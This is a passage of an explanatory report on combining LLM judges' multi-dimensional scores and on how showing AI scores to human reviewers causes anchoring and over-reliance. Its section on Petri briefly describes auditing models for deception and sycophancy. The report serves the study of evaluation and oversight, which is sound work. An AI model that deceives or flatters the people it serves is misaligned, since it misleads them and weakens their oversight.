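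Uneven accuracy across dimensions is a weaker argument for profiles than it first appears. A profile doesn't show which scores to distrust, so someone has to check each dimension against a labelled sample. Once the company has done that, it could instead use a composite that gives the less accurate dimensions less weight or leaves them out.

### One impression, several scores

Three high scores in a profile can amount to only one piece of evidence if the judge based them all on the same overall impression of the answer, which is called the halo effect. A strong correlation between dimensions doesn't prove a halo effect, because good writers often do well on both grammar and argument.

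Sunkavalli therefore used a statistical model to remove the part of the scores explained by essay quality, judge severity and competency difficulty. The remaining correlation between a judge's scores on the five competencies measures halo. It averaged 0.26 across the twelve judges and ranged from 0.15 to 0.49.

It is unclear whether people show less halo than automated judges. In the comparison Sunkavalli planned in advance, the judges showed more halo than trained human raters, who averaged 0.15. But the judges scored Portuguese essays, while the raters scored English ones on different criteria. When the judges scored the English essays on the raters' criteria, they showed less halo than the raters.

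| English essay set | Median judge | Two trained raters |
|---|---|---|
| Set 7 | 0.19 | 0.36 and 0.47 |
| Set 8 | 0.37 | 0.53 and 0.59 |

Even this comparison isn't conclusive, because the raters' estimated values depend heavily on the method. They were between 0 and 0.26 when the model included only human scores, and between 0.36 and 0.59 when it also included the judges' scores. Sunkavalli regards the question as unresolved.

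The evidence is somewhat clearer for a remedy, which is to score each competency in a separate call. When six of the cheaper judges rescored 125 essays this way, the median halo fell from 0.31 to 0.16, and five of the six showed less halo. The test was small, Sunkavalli had not registered it in advance, and less halo doesn't guarantee more accurate scores. Scoring separately also multiplies the number of calls by the number of dimensions.

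A rough calculation shows what the reduction could be worth. If the errors in five equally noisy scores have a correlation of *r* with one another, averaging them reduces random error as much as averaging this many independent scores:

equivalent number of independent scores = 5 / (1 + 4*r*)

With *r* at 0.31, the five scores are worth about 2.2 independent ones. With *r* at 0.16, they are worth about 3.0.

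The halo effect also weakens minimums and automatic failures. If A's accuracy and helpfulness lead the judge to raise its safety score from 4 to 6, A passes a minimum of 5. A company that can afford only one extra call per answer should probably use it to score safety separately.

### Formulas and human judgement

Reviewers who see a profile still have to combine the scores in their heads. Psychologists have studied how well people do this since at least 1954, when Paul Meehl published *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*. He reviewed about 20 comparisons between the predictions of clinicians or other experts and those of statistical formulas. In nearly all of them, the formula did at least as well.

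The formula can be simple. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Robyn Dawes, 1979) describes admissions to a psychology graduate programme at the University of Oregon. The table shows how well several methods predicted the ratings that faculty later gave admitted students. The formulas used exam scores, undergraduate grades and the quality of the undergraduate institution.

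| Method | Correlation with later ratings |
|---|---|
| Admissions committee's ratings | 0.19 |
| Formula fitted to the committee's own ratings | 0.25 |
| Formula with equal weights | 0.48 |

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the committee. Only admitted students received later ratings, and the committee had admitted them because it rated them highly. That left little variation in its ratings, which lowers their correlation with anything else.

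Other studies support this. *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions* (Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues, 2013) pooled studies of hiring and university admissions. Formulas predicted job performance with an average correlation of 0.44, compared with 0.28 for people who combined the information by judgement. Even experts who knew the job and the organisation did worse than the formulas.

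These studies had an outcome to predict, so they could show that formulas did better. Some users of LLM judges also have an outcome to check. A funder can see years later which projects succeeded, and then test whether a formula or a panel would have picked them more reliably. But if people disagree about how much helpfulness to give up for safety, no later event will show whether A, B or C was the best reply, and a formula can't be more accurate than people about a trade-off that is theirs to decide.

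Consistency still matters when there is no outcome data to fit weights to. The formula fitted to the Oregon committee's ratings predicted better than the committee did. The usual explanation is that the formula applied the committee's priorities the same way every time, while the committee's ratings varied with mood, fatigue and the order of the files. A company could similarly ask its reviewers to rank a few dozen profiles and fit weights to their rankings. The weights would reproduce any bias the reviewers share, but two identical profiles would always get the same result.

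A formula also leaves out anything that nobody thought to score. In Meehl's example, a formula predicts whether a professor will go to the cinema tonight, and anyone who knows that he has just broken his leg should overrule it. Netflix's weekly readers found such gaps by reading the explanations, and a score profile would not have revealed them.

Dawes concluded that people are good at choosing which information to consider but poor at combining it. This suggests that a company with an LLM judge should have people choose the dimensions, agree on the weights and look for unusual cases, and should use a formula to combine the scores. The next section describes experiments on whether reviewers judge better or worse after seeing an LLM judge's scores.

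### When weights matter

The choice of weights may have little effect on how models rank. In *FinTrace*, Cao, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how well 13 LLMs use financial data tools to answer questions. They scored each model on nine metrics, six of them with an LLM judge, and ranked the models by the plain average. They then ranked the models again after leaving out one metric at a time, giving the automatically computed metrics more weight, or replacing the average with the median. Each new ranking had a rank correlation of at least 0.974 with the original.

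The measure is Kendall's tau, which depends on how many pairs of models change order. Thirteen models form 78 pairs, so 0.974 means one pair swapped places. With the median, for example, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 3 Flash traded eighth and ninth place, and their original overall scores differed by only 0.004.

Dominance explains much of this stability. In the published scores, Claude Opus 4.6 is at least as good as eight of the other twelve models on every metric and better on most, so no choice of weights could put any of those eight ahead of it. Three of the remaining four beat it only on efficiency. One of these, the small Qwen 3.5 9B, comes last overall but has perfect efficiency scores because it hardly uses the tools. It would rank above Opus only if the two efficiency metrics had about 93% of the weight.

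Weights matter more when the dimensions conflict. Suppose many answers have scores on three dimensions, including safety, with the same spread on each and the same correlation between every pair. One company uses equal weights and another puts half the weight on safety. The table shows how closely their composite scores agree.

| Correlation between dimensions | Correlation between the two composites |
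|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.98 |
| 0 | 0.94 |
| −0.4 | 0.73 |

FinTrace compares whole models, and a strong model tends to be better on most metrics. Drafts of the same reply are often closer in overall quality, and a more cautious draft may be safer because it is less helpful. FinTrace's result therefore provides little evidence about cases like A, B and C.

Dimensions with equal weights can also differ in how much they affect the average. In FinTrace, the models' scores for choosing the right tools range from 0.11 to 0.90, while their scores for avoiding duplicate calls range only from 0.91 to 1.00. Each dimension counts for a ninth of the average, but differences in tool choice can separate two models' averages by nearly nine times as much as differences in duplicate calls. A company should therefore check how widely scores vary on each dimension before assuming that its weights reflect its priorities.

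Cao and colleagues also repeated the scoring with a different judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Only two pairs of models changed places, but the scores on individual dimensions changed much more. Opus's score for factual correctness fell from 2.65 to 1.93 out of 5, while its score for making progress rose from 3.49 to 4.11. These changes largely cancelled out, so its overall score only fell from 0.788 to 0.767. But if a company had required at least 2 for correctness, Opus would have passed with the first judge and failed with DeepSeek. It is therefore more important to measure the judge's severity on each dimension when the scores are kept separate.

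### Designs that keep dimensions apart

Some evaluations combine several scores into an overall score but also have rules that override it. *InvisibleBench* (Madad, 2025) tests chatbots that support people who look after ill or elderly relatives. A judge scores conversations on five dimensions, and safety has a weight of 20%. A chatbot with no automatic failures passes if its overall score is at least 70% and gets a manual check if it scores between 50% and 70%. It fails if it scores below 50% or has any automatic failure.

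Automatic failures include ignoring an explicit statement such as "I want to die", giving a diagnosis, dosing advice or harmful information, and encouraging emotional dependence on the chatbot. Madad tested four models on 17 scenarios each. DeepSeek Chat v3 had the highest overall score, 75.9%, above the pass mark. But even the best model at detecting crises, Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored only 44.8% on that measure. A chatbot that misses most crises could therefore have passed on its overall score alone. For example, a chatbot that scored 40% on safety and 85% on everything else would still average 76%.

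A single mistake by the judge can trigger an automatic failure. If the judge wrongly reports a violation in 2% of conversations, and its errors are independent, a faultless chatbot has a 29% chance of failing at least once in 17 scenarios. A person should therefore confirm each reported violation before it blocks a release, which takes little work if violations are rare. Only an audit of other conversations would reveal violations the judge misses.

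Komarla and Szymanski (2026), in *MERCI Cards*, use a weighted composite to choose a model but not to approve it for release. A MERCI card records the rubric, weights, scores and decision for each version of a system. To choose a model, the team adds up the model's weighted scores and subtracts penalties for cost and delay. To release the system, the judge's overall average and the human reviewers' overall average must both reach a threshold. Both scores on each dimension must also reach a minimum. The team sets these minimums and can use zero for a dimension that doesn't need one.

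Their example is a system from Redo.io, a legal non-profit in California, that writes reports on racial disparities in sentencing. Lawyers can use these reports to challenge a conviction or sentence. An LLM judge and three experts scored 30 reports on nine dimensions, from 0 to 1.

| Dimension | Judge | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing statistical methods | 0.74 | 0.76 |
| Stating the limits of the data | 0.75 | 0.96 |
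| Explaining sample size (each of three dimensions) | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Average of all nine | 0.92 | 0.88 |

The system would have failed a minimum of 0.80 on two dimensions, even though the judge's average of 0.92 looks good enough for release. The experts agreed with the judge that the comparison of methods was weak, but they disagreed about the limits of the data. With both scores on a card, the team can see where to look. It should improve the comparison of methods in the reports, but for the limits of the data it should first find out whether the judge is wrong.

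The experts' averages can't settle this, because the experts barely agreed with one another. Their Krippendorff's alpha was 0.08, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Komarla and Szymanski attributed the low agreement to an ambiguous rubric and decided to revise the system instead of releasing it. They had not set minimums in advance and acknowledge this as a shortcoming.

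Their method of choosing a model can also exaggerate small differences, because it rescales each dimension so that the best candidate gets 1 and the worst gets 0 before adding up the scores. If all candidates score between 0.90 and 0.92 on one dimension, that difference counts as much as a range from 0.40 to 0.90 on another dimension with the same weight. Two settings of Claude Opus both averaged 0.92 and had similar cost and speed, but their composites were 10.92 and 11.94. Anyone who saw only the composites would have overestimated the difference between them.

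Anthropic's Petri, an open-source tool for auditing models, relies even less on a composite. An auditor model holds simulated conversations with the model under test, and a judge then scores each transcript on many dimensions, such as deception and sycophancy. Researchers can sort the transcripts by whichever dimension concerns them to find those worth reading closely.

This use doesn't require a team to agree on how bad deception is relative to sycophancy. But a long list of dimensions produces false alarms. If a judge wrongly gives a high score 1% of the time on each of 30 dimensions, and the errors are independent, about 26% of harmless transcripts will have at least one high score. A team that read every transcript with a high score would spend much of its time on harmless ones, so it needs a stricter cutoff or a shorter list of dimensions for routine checks.

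## How being shown AI scores changes human judgement

A reviewer who sees an LLM judge's score before deciding may reach a different verdict than they would have alone. This can help, because the score carries some information about the item. But people, like LLM judges, are prone to anchoring, and a reviewer who goes along with the judge will repeat the mistakes that human review is partly meant to catch.

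### Counting over-reliance and useful overrides

It is easy to measure how often reviewers agree with an AI, but agreement doesn't show whether they are right. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, distinguish two errors. Over-reliance means accepting the AI's advice when it is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting it when it is right. Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, measure both as rates:

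over-reliance = wrong AI decisions that the person shares / all wrong AI decisions

under-reliance = correct AI decisions that the person departs from / all correct AI decisions

Suppose two reviewers each read all 1,000 answers in the running example and see the judge's verdict on each one at a cutoff of 7. The verdict is wrong for 200 answers. Each reviewer overrides 100 verdicts.

| | Reviewer 1 | Reviewer 2 |
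|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the judge | 90% | 90% |
| Useful overrides (the judge was wrong) | 80 | 20 |
| Harmful overrides (the judge was right) | 20 | 80 |
| Over-reliance | 60% | 90% |
| Under-reliance | 2.5% | 10% |
| Correct verdicts | 860 | 740 |

The judge alone gets 800 answers right. The two reviewers agree with it equally often, but the first gets more than 800 right and the second gets fewer.

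The over-reliance rate can overstate the AI's influence, because people also make some of the same mistakes without help. An answer that sounds right but gives a wrong date may fool both the AI judge and a reviewer who never saw the judge's score. To measure the AI's influence, researchers need a comparison group that works without AI or a record of each reviewer's verdict before they saw the score. Calculating either rate also requires knowing the correct answer. When experts disagree about what is correct, researchers can measure how far people move towards the AI's judgement, but they can't determine whether that move was right.

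### MIT Solve's field experiment

MIT Solve, which runs the screening tool described earlier, also took part in a field experiment on how AI advice affects screeners. *The Narrative AI Advantage*, an earlier version of the research by Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, reports the design and first results. In the experiment, 228 screeners decided which of 48 applications to a health equity competition met the minimum standard for the next round. Seventy-two counted as experts because they worked for MIT Solve, sponsored it or reviewed for it. The other 156 were community volunteers or other outside screeners.

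The researchers compared three conditions: screeners had no AI help, saw only GPT-4's recommendation to pass or fail the application, or saw the recommendation with reasons. They randomly assigned each screener two of these conditions and a set of applications, so differences between the conditions are unlikely to come from differences between the screeners or the applications.

In this earlier version, screeners with either kind of AI help were 9 percentage points more likely to fail an application. Reasons made no significant difference when GPT-4 recommended a pass, or when it recommended a fail on objective criteria, which concern measurable facts. When it recommended a fail on subjective criteria, which are open to interpretation, screeners followed the recommendation 12 percentage points more often if it came with reasons. The effects were similar for experts and non-experts.

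The researchers also tracked mouse clicks. Screeners who clicked more on a recommendation to fail an application on objective grounds were more likely to override it, especially if it came with reasons. This doesn't show that making people look longer would produce more overrides, because screeners who already disagreed may have clicked more to find support for their own view.

None of these figures measures whether the decisions got better. The later version, *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025), reports on quality and covers 3,002 screening decisions. Screeners who saw AI recommendations, with or without reasons, made better decisions than those without AI help. Adding reasons increased compliance further but did not improve decision quality. According to the working paper's abstract, reproduced on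 the blog Ethical Psychology (2025), the researchers judged quality by in-depth expert evaluations. Screeners with AI help were 19 percentage points more likely to side with the AI's recommendation, and this effect was strongest when the AI advised rejection.

In a pass-or-fail decision, every changed verdict either corrects an error or creates one. If adding reasons to the AI's recommendation changed verdicts but not their overall quality, the changes must have created about as many errors as they corrected. Screeners who saw only the recommendation were probably already following it in most of the cases where doing so helped.

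Sources disagree on whether recommendations with reasons were still better than no AI help. The 2025 abstract says they were, but iStart's *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, an undated trade article, quotes the researchers saying that bare recommendations improve quality, "whereas narrative explanations do not". In both accounts, adding reasons to the recommendations didn't help.

The 2025 version also warns that giving screeners reasons may lead them to reject more applications that are unconventional but have high potential. The evidence is tentative, and 48 applications can't include many such cases. But the error would be serious at this stage, because a rejected application gets no second chance.

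### Annotators who saw a model's suggestions

The company in the running example relies on experts' labels to test its judge. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop*, studied how seeing a model's suggestions affects the labels people assign. They registered their hypotheses in advance and hired 410 crowdworkers, who produced over 7,000 annotations.

Most of the experiment used 200 excerpts from conversations in New York about health and vaccine decisions during the COVID-19 pandemic. Annotators marked which of 20 themes, such as mistrust or a wish to get back to normal, appeared in each excerpt. Five annotators read each excerpt, and a theme counted as present if at least three of them marked it.

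One group worked without help. Other groups saw GPT-4's suggestions as a plain list, as a list with a note that it came from AI, or as options already highlighted on the form. The researchers repeated parts of the experiment with suggestions from Llama 3.1 70B and with conversations from Boston.

Annotators in the New York experiment took an average of 54 seconds per excerpt without suggestions and 66 to 91 seconds with them, although the researchers had expected the suggestions to save time. Some of the extra time may have gone into rating the suggestions, which only the groups that saw them had to do. Annotators with suggestions felt more confident and thought they understood the task better. They did about as well as the others on simple comprehension checks, so they had not stopped reading the excerpts.

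Their labels moved a long way towards the model's, however.

| | Without suggestions | With GPT-4's suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's themes that at least three of five people marked | 40% | 81–87% |
| GPT-4's themes that all five people marked | 8% | 28–38% |
| GPT-4's average F1 score, tested on these labels | 0.47 | 0.79 |

The F1 score combines the share of a model's labels that are correct with the share of correct labels that it finds, and 1 is perfect. The 0.79 comes from the group that saw a plain list. Llama's score rose in the same way, from 0.44 to 0.79. The researchers tested the same outputs against different human labels, so neither model had improved.

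Annotators found only four conversation excerpts in which someone based a vaccine decision on data when they worked without GPT-4's list of suggestions, but 19 when they had it. A health department could reach quite different conclusions about how to persuade people depending on which set of labels it used.

Schroeder and colleagues can't say which labels were better. The themes were subjective, and unaided annotators often disagreed, so some suggestions may have pointed out themes people had missed. The annotators were also crowdworkers, and specialists might defer less.

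### Why contaminated labels cannot test the judge

Labels from people who saw a model's suggestions are unsuitable for testing that model, even if the suggestions improved the labels. The model's test score would reflect its influence on the labels as well as its accuracy.

Suppose the experts in the running example had seen the judge's verdicts at a cutoff of 7, and had given in half the times they would otherwise have disagreed. They would then have labelled 60 of the 120 false accepts as acceptable and 40 of the 80 false rejects as unacceptable. If they gave in equally often at every score, the judge's results would look like this:

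| | Experts did not see the verdicts | Experts saw the verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 80% | 90% |
| Kappa | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Sensitivity | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| Specificity | 0.60 | 0.79 |
| Share acceptable at a score of 7 | 67% | 83% |

The last row could lead the company to choose the wrong cutoff. If a false accept is three times as bad as a false reject, the first set of labels puts the cutoff at 8 and the second puts it at 7, because 83% is above the required 75%. A cutoff of 7 would let 120 unacceptable answers reach customers instead of 60.

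Correcting the pass rate for the judge's errors wouldn't solve this, because the estimated error rates would come from the same labels. The correction would give 72%, the share of answers the experts now call acceptable. This is close to the original 70% only because most of the changed labels cancel out, so the company would have little reason to suspect a problem.

Adding reviewers doesn't remove a score's influence if they all see it. In the annotation experiment, all five people marked far more of GPT-4's themes when they could see its suggestions. Much of their agreement with one another came from the shared suggestions, so it is weaker evidence of reliable labels than researchers often assume.

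The company can avoid this by having people label a random sample without seeing the judge's output, and testing the judge against only those labels. Reviewers can still see scores in their everyday work. If they record a verdict before the score appears, that verdict can also serve as an independent label.

### Before or after the reviewer's own judgement

Xiao, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Human-AI Collaborative Essay Scoring*, tested this order with 10 student teachers who had no grading experience and 5 experienced teachers. Working alone, all 15 graded the same 50 English essays by Chinese high-school students. They then saw an AI system's scores, confidence and explanations, and could revise their grades.

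The table shows how well the overall grades matched the reference scores, measured with a version of kappa that penalises large disagreements more than small ones.

| | Alone | After seeing the AI's output |
|---|---|---|
| Novices | 0.53 | 0.66 |
| Experienced teachers | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| AI system | 0.73 | – |

The novices improved significantly, but they would have matched the reference scores even more closely by copying the AI's. The experienced teachers did better with the AI's help than either they or the AI did alone, but their improvement was not statistically significant (p = 0.13).

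Xiao and colleagues conclude that AI help raised novices to the level of experts, because the difference between assisted novices and unassisted teachers was not significant either. With groups of 10 and 5, the test could easily have missed a real difference. No group regraded without AI help, so some of the gains may come from taking a second look. The teachers' revised grades were closer to one another, but as with the annotators, that may be partly because they had all seen the AI scores.

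In *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (Kraft, Theissler and colleagues, 2025), eight sleep-medicine professionals looked for arousals (brief disruptions of sleep) in overnight recordings. In some sessions, they saw an AI's marks from the start. In others, they first marked a recording by hand and then used the AI to check their work. The AI showed either its marks alone or its marks along with its confidence, its decision threshold and the signals that had influenced it.

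Professionals with AI help matched a clinic's annotations better than professionals working alone. When people used the AI to check their own work, results for single events were about 30% better with the version that gave extra information than with the version that showed only marks. Checking afterwards also improved the total counts, which doctors use in diagnosis, but it took longer, and most of the professionals preferred help from the start.

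These results have a similar problem to the contaminated labels. The AI had learned from the clinic's annotations, so a professional who copied the AI's marks would match those annotations better even if the clinic had been wrong. Kraft and colleagues therefore built a second standard, which combined the professionals' unaided marks with the clinic's. But the people whose marks went into it barely agreed with one another (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.11 at best), so neither standard reliably shows who was right.

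Earlier research suggests that judging before seeing the AI's advice has a drawback. According to Le and colleagues, radiologists who judge first tend to use the advice less, even when the AI is more accurate than they are. They also report that people who see the advice first tend to decide faster and with more confidence, but are more prone to anchoring. Vasconcelos and colleagues describe a similar trade-off for interfaces that make people think before accepting advice, for example by making them wait for it. These interfaces reduced reliance on both wrong and correct advice.

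Whether reviewers should judge a case before seeing the AI judge's score therefore depends on the purpose of the review. Someone who labels answers to test the judge should not see its scores until the label is final. If the aim is to maximize correct decisions and the judge is more accurate than its reviewers, as it was for the novices, having them judge first could lead them to reject good advice. The company can test this by storing each reviewer's verdicts from before and after seeing the score, then having another expert decide a sample of the cases in which the verdict changed.

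### A recommendation with reasons

MIT Solve's screeners followed AI recommendations more often when they came with reasons. So did the raters in *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), who checked facts with an AI assistant, whether its verdict was right or wrong. When the assistant's confidence was 0.62 or lower, raters over-relied on its verdict if they also saw its evidence and reasoning, or its confidence. When the verdict was correct, raters who saw it with the reasoning were right 84% to 86% of the time and under-relied on it the least.

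Explanations can also reduce over-reliance, as Vasconcelos and colleagues showed in five studies with 731 people. Participants had to find the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI, which was sometimes wrong. Explanations made no difference to how often people followed wrong advice in easy mazes, but in harder mazes people followed it less often if they saw an explanation than if they saw only the AI's answer. The reduction was larger when the explanation was easier to understand. People also followed wrong advice less often when a correct answer earned them more money.

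The researchers explain this as a choice about effort. A person can solve the task alone, check the AI's answer or simply accept it. An explanation encourages checking only if it makes checking much less work than solving the task. In a hard maze, following a marked path is easier than finding one. But when answering a question about a text, reading the AI's explanation can take as much effort as working out the answer.

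By the same logic, an LLM judge's reasons should be easy to check. If the judge writes that an answer offers a refund after 60 days when the policy allows 30, a reviewer can verify this in seconds. If it writes that the answer isn't empathetic enough, the reviewer has to form an opinion about the whole answer, and may accept the judge's opinion instead. This could explain why reasons raised compliance on subjective criteria in the MIT Solve experiment, although the maze studies did not test such criteria. A company that shows reasons should therefore have the judge quote the passage at fault and the rule it breaks.

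Even a specific reason may not reflect how the judge arrived at its score. Lane and colleagues point out that an LLM produces its rationale the same way as any other text, so it can be plausible without revealing how the model works. In MIT Solve's audit of its own tool, the reasons were also less reliable than the decisions.

Explanations can also lead people to override an AI for reasons other than accuracy. In an experiment in *Preference for Explainable AI* (Chan, 2026), participants acted as lenders and saw an AI's predictions of who would fail to repay. They were more likely to override its most profitable recommendation when an explanation showed that the AI penalised women or non-White borrowers. But when participants' bonuses depended on repayment, they asked for predictions and avoided explanations. A company that wants reviewers to notice unfair reasoning should therefore require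 them to read the explanations, especially if it pays them by results.

### Evidence without a recommendation

Another option is to show reviewers the AI's evidence but not its answer. Le and colleagues tested this with 302 people, who estimated whether each of 12 houses had a low, medium or high price. Everyone saw six facts about each house. One group also saw the AI's answer and the evidence for it, another saw that evidence without the answer, and a third saw the evidence for and against each of the three prices. The AI's answer was wrong for half of the houses.

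| | AI's answer with evidence | Evidence for the AI's answer only | Evidence on all three prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over-reliance | 73.9% | 54.2% | 53.3% |
| Under-reliance | 17.8% | 41.3% | 24.4% |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.27 |

For the two groups that didn't see the AI's answer, the first two rows show how often people's answers matched the AI's when it was wrong and differed when it was right. The Brier score is the average squared gap between people's stated confidence and whether they were right.

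Participants who saw evidence on all three prices had the best Brier score, and the groups took about the same time. Those who saw evidence for an answer without being told the answer often ignored it, probably because they couldn't tell what it supported. Evidence on every option can also mislead people. For one house, it pointed strongly to the wrong price, and all the participants chose that price.

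This result depends on how often the AI is wrong. Showing evidence on all options instead of the AI's answer reduced over-reliance by 20.6 points and increased under-reliance by 6.6 points. If reviewers of pass-or-fail decisions changed by the same amounts, withholding the judge's verdict would reduce errors only if the judge were wrong in more than about 24% of cases. In the running example, the judge is wrong on about 20% of all answers but 27% of those that score 6 to 8, which go to review. Withholding the verdict would therefore slightly reduce errors in the reviewed cases, but would not do so across all answers. This is a rough illustration, because professional reviewers may respond differently than members of the public guessing house prices.

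In a much bigger trial, the organisers of AAAI-26, a large AI conference, withheld scores and recommendations. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes how an AI system reviewed all 22,977 papers that entered full review. Each paper received at least two human reviews and one clearly labelled AI review that listed strengths and weaknesses. The AI reviews did not replace any human reviewers, and committee members could use the AI reviews when making decisions.

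In a voluntary survey, 13.8% of committee respondents said the AI review had changed their evaluation or interpretation of the paper, and 55.6% disagreed. These self-reports don't measure how much the reviews influenced decisions, and people may not notice such an influence. Kraft and colleagues cite a study of radiologists in which the type of explanation affected how much they relied on an AI, mostly without their realizing it.

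The survey may also be unrepresentative. It received 1,434 committee responses about AI reviews, while the committee had over 28,000 members, and those with strong opinions may have been more likely to answer. Every paper in full review received an AI review, so the organisers had no comparison group to show whether the AI reviews changed decisions. A future conference could measure this by withholding the AI reviews of a random selection of papers until after the decisions.

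It would not necessarily be bad if AI reviews affected human evaluations. A reviewer who learns of a real error in a proof should change their mind. Of the committee respondents, 46.6% said the AI review raised concerns that a human reviewer would have had difficulty catching, and 49.4% said it missed points that a human would probably have caught. Reviewers can check a reported error if the AI lists specific weaknesses, but not if it only gives a score of 4 out of 10.

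### Showing or hiding the judge's uncertainty

The evidence is mixed on whether showing the judge's confidence helps reviewers decide when to trust it. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, showing confidence alongside the verdict led to over-reliance. In an interview with the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, a researcher describes the opposite problem among fact-checkers who saw an AI's estimate of the probability that a statement was true. When the AI was very confident, they did worse than it would have done alone, because they sometimes overrode it even when it gave a probability of 95%.

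The two findings are compatible. The first comes from cases where the AI's confidence was fairly low and it was therefore wrong more often, and the second from cases where its confidence was high and it was usually right. Together they suggest that people don't adjust their trust to the stated confidence as much as they should.

The experienced teachers in the essay experiment rated the AI's confidence as its most helpful output, at 4.8 out of 5. The researchers did not test a version without the confidence display, so it is unclear whether it improved decisions. They found that people were most useful where the AI was least sure. On essays with confidence below 0.2, agreement with the reference scores was 0.68 for experienced teachers, 0.57 for novices and 0.55 for the part of the system that wrote explanations.

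This supports using the judge's confidence to decide which cases go to a person, whether or not that person sees it. Reviewers who receive only uncertain cases will guess that the judge was unsure, even when its confidence is hidden. Mixing in some audit cases would make this harder to guess.

If the company does show uncertainty, it should use a figure from its labelled sample, such as "experts accepted 38% of answers with this score", rather than the judge's stated confidence. None of these experiments tested whether reviewers make better use of a calibrated figure.

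### A total or a score profile

None of the experiments in this section compares a score profile with a single total, and any conclusion about the two has to come from experiments with other displays. Graders in the essay experiment saw both the overall score and separate scores for content, language and structure, so the results can't show which display was better.

The maze studies suggest that a profile has an advantage over a single total. A reviewer who sees a low safety score next to two high scores knows to check safety first, which should make checking easier and so reduce over-reliance. The advantage will be small if the reviewer has to search a long answer for an unspecified safety problem, so a low score should come with the passage that caused it.

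In the 2025 version of their MIT Solve study, Lane and colleagues found that screeners were more likely to follow the AI when its assessments were consistent across criteria. Three high criterion scores could therefore persuade a reviewer more than one high total, even if they only reflect a halo effect. In the annotation experiment, people adopted GPT-4's suggestions on many separate themes, which shows that detail does not prevent anchoring.

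A direct trial would be fairly simple. Researchers could randomly assign reviewers to see a total, a profile or no scores, and compare their verdicts with those of experts who had seen no scores. The trial would need enough cases in which the judge is wrong, since only these can reveal over-reliance. For an 80% chance of detecting a fall in over-reliance from 70% to 55%, it would need about 160 decisions on such cases for each display. If the judge is wrong 20% of the time, that means about 800 decisions per display, and more if each reviewer makes many of them. Adding extra cases in which the judge is wrong would reduce the number of decisions needed, but reviewers who notice many mistakes may start to distrust the scores and behave differently than they do at work.
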